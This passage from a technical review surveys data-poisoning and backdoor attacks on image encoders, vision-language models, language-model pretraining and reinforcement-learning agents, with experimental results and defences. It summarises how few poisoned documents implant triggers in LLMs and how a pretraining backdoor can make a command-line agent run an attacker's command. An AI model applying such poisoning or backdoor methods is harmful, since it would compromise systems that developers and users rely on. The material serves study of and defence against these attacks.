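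Leaving $v_\perp$ at 0.8 and raising $\alpha$ to 2.4 would give the same cosine, since only the ratio of the two lengths matters. The split is still useful because it suggests what earlier data-poisoning attacks lacked. They trained the encoder to associate the trigger with dogs but did little to make it ignore the panda.

Noisy Alignment creates training pairs in which one crop shows an unrelated picture with the trigger and the other shows the target class. The unrelated picture varies between poisoned images, from a panda to a tree, for example. Only the trigger is reliably present, so the encoder learns to disregard the rest of the picture when it sees the trigger. When the researchers fed such pairs directly into training, the part of the representations at right angles to the target direction shrank as the backdoor formed, which supported this explanation.

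The main comparison used ImageNet-100 with about 650 poisoned images, or 0.5% of the data. Besides the attacks already described, it included CTRL, which hides a faint trigger in an image's frequencies, and BLTO, which uses a neural network to generate the trigger.

| Attack success rate | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 50.9% | 70.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| CTRL | 1.1% | 4.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
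| CorruptEncoder (improved version) | 55.1% | 20.4% | 26.1% | 42.1% |
| BLTO | 45.1% | 77.6% | 31.6% | 51.0% |
| Noisy Alignment | 84.8% | 71.4% | 97.1% | 64.8% |
| BadEncoder (attacker controls training) | 97.1% | 98.4% | 94.2% | 95.1% |

Noisy Alignment did best among the data-poisoning attacks on three of the four methods. BLTO scored higher on BYOL, but its trigger looks enough like the target class to mislead a clean encoder too. After Chen and colleagues corrected for this, BLTO's success rate on BYOL was 47.1%, and Noisy Alignment led the other data-poisoning attacks by 1.2 to 45.9 points. Noisy Alignment's success rate exceeded 50% even when 0.2% of the data was poisoned. With four target classes, each with its own trigger, its success rate on SimSiam was 92.7%.

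The paper understates the poisoning rate in two other tests. On CIFAR-10, Noisy Alignment succeeded in 72.6% to 85.6% of cases with about 2,500 of the 50,000 training images poisoned, which is 5%, not the stated 0.5%. In a test on CLIP, it succeeded in 100% of cases with 250 of 50,000 images poisoned, which is 0.5%, not the stated 0.05%.

Results for older attacks also differ greatly between laboratories. Using MoCo v2 and 100 ImageNet classes, Zhang and colleagues measured attack success rates of 96.2% for CorruptEncoder and 5.5% for SSL-Backdoor, while Chen and colleagues measured 55.1% and 50.9%. The two groups used different sets of 100 classes, and the choice of target class and trigger may matter a lot. Each group also found that its own new attack performed much better than the others on MoCo v2, so the exact ranking of attacks is uncertain. However, both groups showed that poisoning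 0.5% of the data is enough to create an effective backdoor.

### Changing the crops

Noisy Alignment depends on one crop showing the trigger and the other showing the target class. Chen and colleagues therefore tested a defence that requires each crop to cover at least 80% of the picture. Two such crops must share at least 60% of the picture, so they can't show entirely separate parts of it.

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Attack success rate |
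|---|---|---|
| Usual random crops | 66.1% | 82.3% |
| Crops of at least 80% | 42.9% | 0.5% |
| No random cropping | 36.1% | 0.9% |

The defence removed the backdoor almost completely but lowered accuracy by 23 points. The researchers also tried distillation, training a new encoder to imitate the backdoored one on a clean subset of the data. This reduced the attack's success rate to below 1%, but accuracy again fell considerably.

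Existing detectors worked reasonably well on the small pictures of CIFAR-10 but much worse on ImageNet-100. For example, the detector DeDe found 73% of the poisoned pictures on CIFAR-10 and 49% on ImageNet-100. Only 57% of the pictures it flagged on ImageNet-100 were poisoned.

### Checking an encoder that somebody else trained

Developers who download an encoder usually can't change how it was trained or inspect the training data. Three defences published in 2026 address this situation.

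BackdoorIDS needs only the suspect encoder and the picture being checked. It divides the picture into 256 squares, covers them one by one in random order, and records how the representation changes. An ordinary picture's representation changes gradually. If the picture has a trigger, the trigger dominates the representation, which hardly changes until enough of the trigger is covered and then jumps. BackdoorIDS groups the successive representations by similarity and flags the picture if they form more than one group.

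*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares the suspect encoder with others that the defender trusts. Large encoders trained independently tend to agree on which pictures are similar, so disagreement about one picture may indicate tampering. The defender trains a network on clean pictures to score how well the suspect encoder's representation of a picture fits the trusted ones. A related network can repair a suspicious representation so that the defender doesn't have to reject the picture.

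The method's theorem states that, on average, the ideal score separates matching representations from mismatched ones by at least their mutual information, $I(Z^s; Z^r)$, which measures how much can be learned about one from the other. The proof models tampering as pairing the trusted representations with a suspect representation from a different, randomly chosen picture. But an attacker who moves a picture only to a closely related class, such as from one dog breed to another, might cause a much smaller disagreement.

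In DEFUSE, the defender adapts a public image generator to turn the suspect encoder's representations back into pictures, then uses a trusted encoder to compare each picture with the original image. If a triggered photograph of a car has the representation of a banana, the generator produces a picture of a banana and the comparison reveals the mismatch.

| Defence | What the defender needs | Attacks in the main tests | Result |
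|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorIDS | The picture and the suspect encoder | BadEncoder, DRUPE, BadCLIP, BadVision | Caught 83–97% of triggered pictures; flagged 17–28% of clean ones |
| Platonic Defense | Trusted encoders; clean pictures | Seven attacks on image encoders, including Noisy Alignment and CorruptEncoder | Average success rate fell from 99.18% to 3.43% |
| DEFUSE | An image generator; a trusted encoder; mostly clean pictures | SSL-Backdoor, CTRL, BLTO, Carlini and Terzis's backdoor, BadEncoder, DRUPE, BadCLIP | Caught 75.5–98% of triggered pictures; 77–92.3% of flagged pictures were triggered |

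The BackdoorIDS tests only include attacks that tamper with the encoder directly, so they don't show how well BackdoorIDS detects backdoors that come from poisoned data. It also has trouble with heavily compressed images. On one CLIP encoder, detection failed completely when JPEG quality dropped below 40 out of 100.

The tests of the Platonic Defense are the most encouraging for a defender, partly because they include Noisy Alignment and partly because accuracy on clean pictures did not fall. Accuracy on triggered pictures rose from 0.60% to 66.49%. The tests used DINO encoders, on which seven attacks had an average success rate of 99.18% before the defense. Since no rate can exceed 100%, every attack must have succeeded at least 94% of the time, including SSL-Backdoor, which had done far worse in the earlier comparisons.

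The main weakness of the Platonic Defense is its reliance on trusted encoders. Chen and colleagues tested the defense against an attacker who could also compromise some or all of its four reference encoders. With one compromised, the attack failed in three of the four cases and succeeded 25.7% of the time in the other. With two compromised, the success rate ranged from 0% to 78.2%, and with all four it was 100%. Encoders trained on the same scraped images might share a backdoor, so a defender would need references with different training data as well as different designs.

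### False alarms

False alarm rates matter because triggered pictures are likely to be rare. In the BackdoorIDS tests, 5% of the pictures had a trigger. Against BadEncoder, the method caught 95.78% of these and wrongly flagged 17.38% of the clean ones. Out of 1,000 pictures, it would flag about 48 triggered pictures and 165 clean ones. If only one picture in 1,000 had a trigger, there would be about 181 false alarms for each triggered picture caught. Huang and colleagues count every flagged picture as a classification failure, so their measure of accuracy on clean pictures fell from 79.11% to 65.69%.

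DEFUSE has a similar problem. Against SSL-Backdoor, it caught 85.2% of triggered pictures, and 81% of the pictures it flagged were triggered. Several weaker detectors in the same test were right about half the time, roughly what guessing would give if half the pictures were triggered. If so, DEFUSE also flagged about 20% of the clean pictures. At those rates, if 1% of pictures were triggered, only about 4% of the pictures it flagged would be triggered.

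Chen and colleagues ran a harder test in which 1% of the data was poisoned and each defence could remove at most 10% of the data. Almost all the defences failed. DEFUSE and one other detector reduced the attack's success rate to 10% or less, but only for Carlini and Terzis's backdoor. As with PatchSearch, adding a classifier trained with 10,000 clean pictures made DEFUSE much better at finding the poisoned ones.

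An attacker who knows about DEFUSE can also add a faint pattern to a triggered picture to make the reconstruction match the picture more closely. This reduced the detector's AUROC to 0.78. AUROC is the chance that the detector ranks a random triggered picture as more suspicious than a random clean one. Adding random noise to the pictures before checking them raised the AUROC to 0.90. Chen and colleagues did not report whether an attacker could prepare for the noise as well.

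### A backdoor in a clustering system

A clustering system sorts pictures into groups without labels, so an attacker can corrupt its output even if no one trains a classifier. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* attacks systems that train an encoder and a clustering layer together. The contrastive loss makes the encoder represent the trigger as a stable feature. A second loss reinforces this effect by pushing both views of a picture toward the same cluster.

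In the main experiments, each class had its own trigger during training. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the researchers tested the system on pictures with triggers from other classes.

| Clustering accuracy of the poisoned model | Pictures without a trigger | Pictures with a mismatched trigger |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | 88.4% | 73.3% |
| ImageNet-Dogs | 25.1% | 10.1% |
| STL-10 | 76.5% | 10.4% |

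Adding the triggers to pictures given to a clean model lowered accuracy by at most 0.5 points, so the damage came from what the poisoned model had learned. The attack also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures of dogs, from 36.6% for a clean model to 25.1%, which might alert the owner.

This attack used much more poisoned data than the attacks on encoders. At a 5% poisoning rate, the lowest tested, accuracy on triggered pictures fell by only about 2 points on ImageNet-10, but it fell to 9.3% on STL-10. Giving each class a separate trigger also requires the attacker to know each picture's class. When the researchers poisoned only one class of ImageNet-10, accuracy on triggered pictures was 80.5%.

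Distilling a clean model into the poisoned one, using a manually checked tenth of the data, again helped, raising accuracy on triggered ImageNet-10 pictures from 73.3% to 85.8%. But a defender who already has a clean model for the same task could use that instead, so this defence makes most sense when the poisoned model is better in some other way.

### Models built on a backdoored encoder

Many vision-language models, which describe pictures or answer questions about them, combine an image encoder with a language model. A backdoor in the encoder can affect the combined system even when the language model is clean. Huang and colleagues tested this with BadVision, an attack on the CLIP encoder inside LLaVA-1.5. They asked the model to describe photographs containing the trigger and counted the attack as successful if the caption mentioned the main concept of the attacker's target, which happened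 99% of the time.

DeDe caught only 7% of the triggered photographs in this test, while BackdoorIDS caught 97% and reduced the attack's success rate to 3%. However, BackdoorIDS's false alarms again lowered the caption score for ordinary photographs, from 85.3 to 68.7. BadVision alters the encoder directly, so the test shows the danger of downloading a compromised encoder, but not whether poisoning a small share of the encoder's training data would work as well.

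None of these studies connected a backdoored encoder to a control policy, such as that of the delivery robot in the earlier example. The mechanism suggests that a backdoor could affect the policy too. If a trigger made the encoder represent a picture of an approaching car as an empty road, a policy trained on that frozen encoder would probably send the robot into the road. But a backdoor doesn't always affect every model built on an encoder. Carlini and Terzis found that one could work in zero-shot classification and fail with a linear probe on the same encoder, and they could not explain why. A backdoor might also be less effective if training the policy changes the encoder or if the policy combines several camera frames.

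## Language-model pretraining runs that vary the amount of poison

A large language model begins its training much as an image encoder does, on unlabelled data that nobody has checked item by item. In this stage, called pretraining, the model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The text itself supplies the right answers, so this is self-supervised learning. The loss is

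$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\mathcal{L}}$$

where $p$ is the model's probability for the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the usual score of how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

Most of the experiments on image encoders kept the dataset the same size, so the number of poisoned images and their share of the data rose together. Whether an attack depends on the number or the share matters for language models, because developers train larger models on more text. Attacks become harder as datasets grow if the attacker must poison a fixed share of the data, but not if a fixed number of documents is enough.

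### A near-constant number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch to separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of compute, so the largest model saw 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and ran every combination three times.

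The poisoned documents linked a trigger phrase to meaningless text. To measure the backdoor, the researchers added the trigger to 300 test prompts and recorded how much the perplexity of the models' output rose. A rise of 50 already indicates noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The result stayed the same even though the share fell by a factor of 22. The experiment tried only three counts, so the number needed could have varied between 100 and 250 from one model to another. However, the backdoors appeared at similar stages of training in models of different sizes, especially with 500 documents, which supports the claim that the number is nearly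 constant.

Part of the reason may be that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the extra clean text. That can't be the whole explanation, because Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and the attack worked about equally well. Extra clean text seems to dilute this kind of poison very little, perhaps because it hardly ever contains the trigger and so doesn't contradict what the model has learned about the trigger.

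Another experiment used less compute and tested a different behaviour. The researchers resumed the training of a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Each example was less effective when many appeared in the same training step, possibly because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

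The pattern also held for fine-tuning a finished model with 8 billion parameters. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

### What further clean training does

Souly and colleagues continued training the language-switching models on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate fell slowly from close to 100%. How fast it fell depended on how the poison had been spread through the earlier data, but the researchers could not identify a rule from only three cases. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Clean training therefore weakens such a backdoor, but a developer can't yet predict how much would be enough.

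### How overall quality falls

An attacker, or simply a careless data collector, may also make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this damage as the relative rise in perplexity on clean text:

$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of training tokens that are poisoned, and the two perplexities come from models with the same design, token budget and training schedule. If the clean model has a perplexity of 20 and the poisoned one 21, $\Delta$ is 0.05.

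They trained models of five sizes, from 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on 8.7 to 39.9 billion tokens. The poison was either random characters or passages that switched language. It contained a trigger, but the test text did not, so the experiment measured side effects on ordinary text. The results fitted a power law:

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

The fitted exponent $a$ is generally not a whole number, and it changes during training. It starts near 1, then falls towards 0 in the smaller models, so the damage depends less and less on the poison rate, and rises above 1 in the larger models. At the end of the planned training, both $C$ and $a$ were higher for larger models. Longer training of the largest model may account for part of this difference, because the formula that set the token budgets gives it about 20 billion tokens, half of what the paper lists.

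### Why a smooth model gives a square

A fractional exponent is surprising because Halder and colleagues proved that smooth models generally have $a = 2$. Suppose that training reaches the minimum of a mixed loss,

$$L_\varepsilon(\theta) = (1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \varepsilon\,L_{\text{poison}}(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and that both losses are analytic, meaning that a power series describes them exactly near the clean optimum $\theta_0$. Suppose also that the loss curves upwards in every direction there. Then the poison moves the optimum by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$:

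$$\theta_\varepsilon - \theta_0 = -\varepsilon H^{-1}g + O(\varepsilon^2), \qquad \Delta \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,g^{\top}H^{-1}GH^{-1}g$$

The vector $g$ gives the direction and strength of the poison's push on the parameters at the clean optimum, $H$ is the curvature of the clean training loss, and $G$ is the curvature of the test loss. The test loss has zero slope at its minimum, so a small step away raises it only in proportion to the square of the step's length.

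For example, suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$, with clean loss $\theta^2/2$ and poison loss $(\theta-1)^2/2$. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data is poisoned, the mixed loss has its minimum at $\theta = \varepsilon$, where the clean loss is $\varepsilon^2/2$. Poisoning 1% of the data therefore raises the clean loss by 0.00005, and poisoning 2% raises it by 0.0002, four times as much.

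Real training stops before it reaches the optimum, so the test loss still has a nonzero slope and the damage includes a term proportional to $\varepsilon$. Over a limited range of poison rates, the sum of a linear and a quadratic term can look like a power law with an exponent between 1 and 2, so a fitted exponent in that range is weak evidence for a more unusual mechanism. An exponent below 1 is harder to explain this way.

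### A solvable model with rare, informative examples

Halder and colleagues obtained fractional exponents from a regression problem with heavy-tailed data, in which a few very large examples carry much of the information. The size $U$ of a clean example satisfies $\mathbb{P}(U>t)=t^{-q}$, where $q$ is the tail parameter. When $q=2$, one example in 100 is larger than 10 and one in 10,000 is larger than 100. Each example concerns one of many dimensions, and the learner caps the influence of any example at $\tau$. A low cap discards real information, but a high cap gives the poison more influence, because poisoned examples have the maximum influence the cap allows. The learner uses the best cap for the actual poison rate.

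The outcome depends on how much data there is per dimension. Leaving out constants, the damage is

$$\underbrace{\tau^{-q}+\varepsilon\tau^{2}}_{\text{few examples per dimension}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \underbrace{\left(\tau^{-(q-1)}+\varepsilon\tau\right)^2}_{\text{many examples per dimension}}$$

If data is scarce, a poisoned example dominates whichever dimension it lands in and causes an error of about $\tau^2$ there. The poison rate determines how many dimensions are affected. If data is plentiful, every dimension receives some poison, but clean examples dilute it to $\varepsilon\tau$ before the error is squared. With the best $\tau$, the damage is of order $\varepsilon^{q/(q+2)}$ when data is scarce and $\varepsilon^{2-2/q}$ when it is plentiful. For $q=2$, these are $\varepsilon^{0.5}$ and $\varepsilon$.

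| Model | Exponent $a$ | Doubling the poison rate multiplies damage by | Removing 99% of the poison divides damage by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, trained to its optimum | 2 | 4 | 10,000 |
| Heavy-tailed, much data per dimension | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| Heavy-tailed, little data per dimension | 0.5 | 1.4 | 10 |

Filtering out poisoned data prevents less damage when the exponent is low. With an exponent of 0.5, a filter that removes 99% of the poison still leaves 10% of the damage.

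The theorems apply to the regression problem. To connect it to language models, Halder and colleagues argue that limited training time acts like the cap, because a model learns slowly in directions where the loss is nearly flat. They measured the curvature of one 168-million-parameter model and found the heavy tail on which this argument depends. Several other assumptions remain untested, and Halder and colleagues present the argument only as a plausible mechanism.

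### Number or share

The two papers appear to conflict because they measure different things. Souly and colleagues counted the documents needed to teach a model a response to a rare trigger. Halder and colleagues tracked how poison changes predictions on ordinary text, where training on clean documents keeps correcting the model's predictions.

If a developer keeps 250 poisoned documents in the dataset and adds 20 times as much clean text, the poisoned share falls by a factor of about 20. If the damage to ordinary text follows the power law with $a=1$, it falls by the same factor, while the backdoor survives. The same documents can therefore leave a working backdoor and no visible loss of quality. At the 0.00016% share in the largest run, the same power law implies general damage of 1/625 of its value at a 0.1% share. This figure is only a rough guide because, according to the theory, the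 exponent may change at very low poison rates.

The number of poisoned documents is therefore a better guide to whether a dataset could contain a backdoor, while the share of bad data is a better guide to how much it lowers overall quality. Image encoders show a similar contrast between backdoors and general damage.

### Surviving later training

Most people use a language model only after post-training, in which developers train it further on example conversations and on human preferences between answers so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. In their pretraining runs, Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor would survive post-training.

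Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then applied clean post-training. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect. Depending on the attack, the models produced gibberish after a trigger (for up to 100% of prompts), repeated private instructions after a trigger, or favoured a chosen product or false fact without a trigger. The fourth attack, meant to make models comply with harmful requests, did not make them measurably less safe. The gibberish attack also survived post-training at a poison rate of 0.001%, or about a million tokens. All the models were trained on the same amount of text, so these results can't show whether the number of poisoned tokens or their share of the data mattered.

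Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous outcome, in which a command-line agent runs a command chosen by the attacker. They again poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens. The post-training was clean and ended with reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted a success if it issued the attacker's command at least once.

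| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text in the user's own request | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string added to the agent's input | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 attempts raises these figures. If a single attempt on a prompt had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 32 attempts would succeed about 28% of the time. Still, post-training did little to remove the backdoor. With the ordinary trigger, the attack's success rate on the largest model was 92.0% after the first stage of post-training and 92.7% after the last. Without a trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they scored about as well as clean models on tests of ability.

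The wording of the poison made a large difference. The table shows results for the more effective of two versions. With the other version, the largest model's success rates were 3.2% and 0%.

Hu and colleagues also lowered the poison rate for the largest model and the rare trigger. The success rate was 20.0% at a poison rate of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005% (2,500 documents). Each figure comes from a single training run, and results vary a lot between runs. The 20.0% is nearly double the 10.5% average of three runs with the same settings. The result at 2,500 documents shows that the backdoor can survive, but only weakly. Since 250 documents were enough for a strong gibberish backdoor before post-training, the number of documents an attacker needs depends on the behaviour and on what happens to the model after pretraining.

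Larger models were more vulnerable in every configuration that Hu and colleagues tried. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2025) reports the same tendency in fine-tuning, across 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. But Zhang and colleagues saw this tendency clearly in only one of their four attacks, the one that made models repeat their instructions.

### Extrapolating to frontier models

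The largest of these pretraining runs used 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, while the largest commercial models train on trillions of tokens. In a run of 10 trillion tokens, 250 documents of the same length would be about 0.000004% of the data, roughly a fortieth of the smallest share that produced a working backdoor in these runs. The number of documents needed may stay constant at that scale, but no published run in this group has tested this. The experiments also provide little evidence about models that train for unusually long, because Souly and colleagues trained on at most about 40 tokens per parameter, and did so only for their two smaller models.

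Commercial developers also treat their data differently. The researchers placed the poison directly in the training set, so the 250 documents are those that must get past filtering and deduplication. An attacker might have to publish many more. Gibberish is probably easier to filter out than fluent text. (A later section covers activists who try to poison web text and how such text reaches training sets.) Many developers now finish pretraining with a phase that gives extra weight to high-quality data. This could weaken a backdoor, as further clean training did, or reinforce it if some poison gets into the favoured data.

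The power law for overall quality is even harder to extrapolate. Among models of at most 1.3 billion parameters, its exponent changed with both model size and training time, so an exponent fitted to one model can't predict how much a given share of poison would harm a model a hundred times larger.

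## Experiments that corrupt rewards and recorded data in agent training

The theorems on false rewards and false records mostly cover agents that use tables or linear models. Agents that control robots usually use neural networks, so researchers have to find out by experiment how much performance these agents lose when trained on false data. They corrupt the data, train the agent, and measure its return in the true environment. The attacks described here need no trigger, and nearly all of them aim only to lower that return.

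Most of the experiments use a few simulated tasks. In Hopper, a one-legged robot learns to hop forward, and in Walker2d, a two-legged robot learns to walk. HalfCheetah is the running task described earlier. The learning algorithms vary more than the tasks. DQN trains a network to estimate Q-values and picks the action with the highest estimate. PPO adjusts the policy directly in small steps, using only the latest experience. SAC trains a policy and Q-networks together and gives the policy a bonus for varied actions. TD3 resembles SAC, but its policy always chooses the same action in a given state.

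### Choosing which updates to poison

An agent that learns online alternates between collecting a batch of experience and updating its policy. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) introduced VA2C-P, an early attack on this process. The attacker can alter the batch before at most $C$ of the $K$ updates, and the size of each change is limited. The attacker doesn't know the environment and learns about it by watching the agent.

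To decide how to alter a batch, the attacker trains a value network on the true rewards and searches for the change that would most lower the return of the agent's next policy. This requires simulating the update on a copy of the agent. A white-box attacker copies the real policy, while a black-box attacker trains an imitation of it and must still know which learning algorithm the agent uses.

To decide when to attack, the attacker compares the next policy with and without the poison. A large difference means the update is vulnerable. The attacker can poison at most $C$ of $K$ updates. After $k$ updates, $c$ of them poisoned, the attacker poisons the current one if its difference ranks in the top $(C-c)/(K-k)$ of those seen so far. For example, with a budget of 100 poisoned updates out of 1,000, an attacker who has poisoned 40 by the halfway point has 60 left for the remaining 500 updates,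 and so poisons an update if its difference ranks in the top 12%.

Sun and colleagues tested the attack on PPO and three related algorithms in five tasks. In almost all cases, it lowered the reward more than the same poison applied at random times. Random changes to the rewards often had little effect and sometimes helped the agent. The attack also worked on SAC when the attacker could alter every batch.

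### Attacking without knowing the algorithm

Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed the need for the attacker to know the agent's learning algorithm. Their attacker consistently applies a false reward function, so the agent learns normally but learns a different task, which they call an adversarial MDP.

They built two attacks in this way. In action evasion, the attacker generates a random policy and penalises the agent whenever its action is close to that policy's. The agent learns to avoid some actions in every state, including good actions in some states. In a maze, it might learn never to take the only turning that leads to the exit. In action inducing, the attacker penalises every action that is not close to the random policy's, so the agent learns to follow that policy. As with the attacks on no-regret learners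 in the theorems, the attacker rarely has to intervene once the agent avoids the penalised actions.

The tests covered eight tasks and six algorithms, including PPO, SAC, TD3 and two variants of DQN. A baseline attacker changed the reward by the same amount at random moments. In Hopper, training lasted 600,000 steps, and the attacker could apply at most 100 penalties of 25 each per episode. The table gives the highest return that any version of the agent reached during training, averaged over ten runs.

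| Share of Hopper steps corrupted | SAC, random moments | SAC, action evasion | TD3, random moments | TD3, action evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,496 | 3,496 | 3,502 | 3,502 |
| 0.1% | 3,468 | 3,463 | 3,580 | 3,443 |
| 0.5% | 3,414 | 3,335 | 3,524 | 2,845 |
| 1% | 3,355 | 2,220 | 3,482 | 159 |
| 2% | 3,492 | 55 | 3,021 | 23 |

With 2% of the steps corrupted, action evasion kept both agents from learning to hop, while the same number of changes at random moments barely affected SAC. The random baseline is weak partly because its changes don't depend on what the agent does. If all episodes lasted equally long, these changes would shift every policy's expected return by the same amount and leave the policies' ranking unchanged.

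In other experiments, both attacks failed in a few cases, such as one DQN variant on LunarLander, and which attack did more damage varied with the task and the algorithm. The penalties were also easy to notice. A good Hopper agent earns about 4 per step, so a developer who rejected implausible rewards would probably have blocked a penalty of 25. Xu and colleagues chose large penalties because small ones might not have affected learning at all.

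Xu and colleagues also compared action evasion with the black-box version of VA2C-P, under the limits that Sun and colleagues had used. The victim was a PPO agent learning to control a simulated swimming robot. Its average reward per episode over all of training was 30.1 without an attack, 25.5 under VA2C-P and 14.8 under action evasion. Computing the attack took 7,050 seconds for VA2C-P and 136 seconds for action evasion. The comparison covered only one task, and Xu and colleagues ran it themselves.

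More recent studies examine attacks on agents that learn in other ways. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) considers agents that adapt to a new task from a record of their recent experience. The attacker corrupts a fixed share of the rewards during adaptation, and an adaptive version also uses the agent's past behaviour to choose the false rewards. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) considers agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. The attacker can influence only the data, but small errors in the model's predictions can build up over the steps of a plan. A survey, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), also describes attacks that shift when rewards arrive, which can greatly slow learning even if the system verifies timestamps securely.

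### A benchmark for corrupted records

For offline training, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, introduced the tests that most later work on robust offline algorithms has followed. Each record contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The tests corrupt one of these in 30% of the records, using logs that a SAC agent produced while it was still learning. Random corruption of a state adds noise to each of its $d$ numbers:

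$$\hat{s} = s + \lambda\cdot\mathrm{std}(s), \qquad \lambda \sim \mathrm{Uniform}[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^d$$

Here $\mathrm{std}(s)$ is the standard deviation of each number across the log, and $\epsilon$ is 1 in the main tests. If a joint angle has a standard deviation of 0.2 radians, the noise changes it by up to 0.2 radians. The same formula applies to actions and next states. A corrupted reward becomes a random number between $-30\epsilon$ and $30\epsilon$. In the adversarial version, the attacker uses an already trained Q-function to choose the most harmful change within the same limits, except for rewards, which the attacker multiplies by $-\epsilon$.

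Yang and colleagues compared several algorithms, including EDAC, implicit Q-learning (IQL) and Robust IQL (RIQL), their improved version of IQL. EDAC is a pessimistic method that trains many Q-networks and relies on their low estimates. IQL estimates how much better each recorded action was than the usual choice in that state, then trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to the better ones. It never has to evaluate an action that isn't in the log. Scores run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert, and the table averages them over HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper.

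| Corrupted part | EDAC, random | IQL, random | RIQL, random | EDAC, adversarial | IQL, adversarial | RIQL, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 1.0 | 33.5 | 39.4 | 12.4 | 34.4 | 52.2 |
| Actions | 77.1 | 63.3 | 72.7 | 33.4 | 31.0 | 53.8 |
| Rewards | 15.2 | 59.1 | 70.5 | 39.6 | 57.8 | 65.0 |
| Next states | 0.7 | 18.6 | 57.6 | 1.2 | 9.3 | 54.0 |
| All four | 23.5 | 43.6 | 60.0 | 21.7 | 33.1 | 56.2 |

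False next states did the most harm to EDAC and IQL, while false states did the most harm to RIQL. Plain imitation of the log, which ignores rewards, lost only 0.4% of its score under random corruption, but its average score was just 23.7. EDAC did well with noisy actions but failed almost completely with noisy states or next states. On Walker2d, corrupting just 10% of the records badly damaged EDAC's performance, unless only the actions were corrupted.

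### How RIQL limits the damage

The Q-network learns to match a target, $r + \gamma V(s')$, where $V(s')$ is the estimated value of the next state. On Hopper, Yang and colleagues found that false rewards hardly changed the distribution of these targets, but false next states produced a heavy tail of extreme ones. With an ordinary squared loss, a few extreme targets can dominate training. RIQL replaces it with the Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors:

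$$\ell(x) = \begin{cases} x^2/(2\delta) & \text{if } |x|\le\delta\\ |x|-\delta/2 & \text{if } |x|>\delta\end{cases}$$

With $\delta = 1$, an error of 100 adds 99.5 to the loss, compared with 5,000 for $x^2/2$, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the error is no larger than for an error of 1.

RIQL also trains several Q-networks and uses a low quantile of their estimates. The networks disagree more about corrupted records, so these records get lower values and the policy imitates them less. Standard IQL takes the lower of two estimates for a similar purpose, but this pushed the values down without limit when the recorded next states were false. RIQL's third change rescales the numbers in each state to a common range. All three changes helped when Yang and colleagues corrupted every part of the records at once, and the Huber loss helped most.

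### Flatter solutions

*Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Xu and Chen, 2025) responds to RIQL's weakness with false states by changing how the value network trains. Xu and Chen suspected that corrupted data leads training to sharp minima, where a small change in the network's weights greatly increases the loss. Sharpness-aware minimisation first moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that increases the loss fastest. It then calculates the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights, which steers training towards regions where the loss is also low for nearby weights.

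They tested it with false states, and with a mixture of false states, actions and rewards, again in 30% of the data.

| Average score | IQL | IQL with sharpness-aware training | RIQL | RIQL with sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random corruption | 34.5 | 44.4 | 34.0 | 39.5 |
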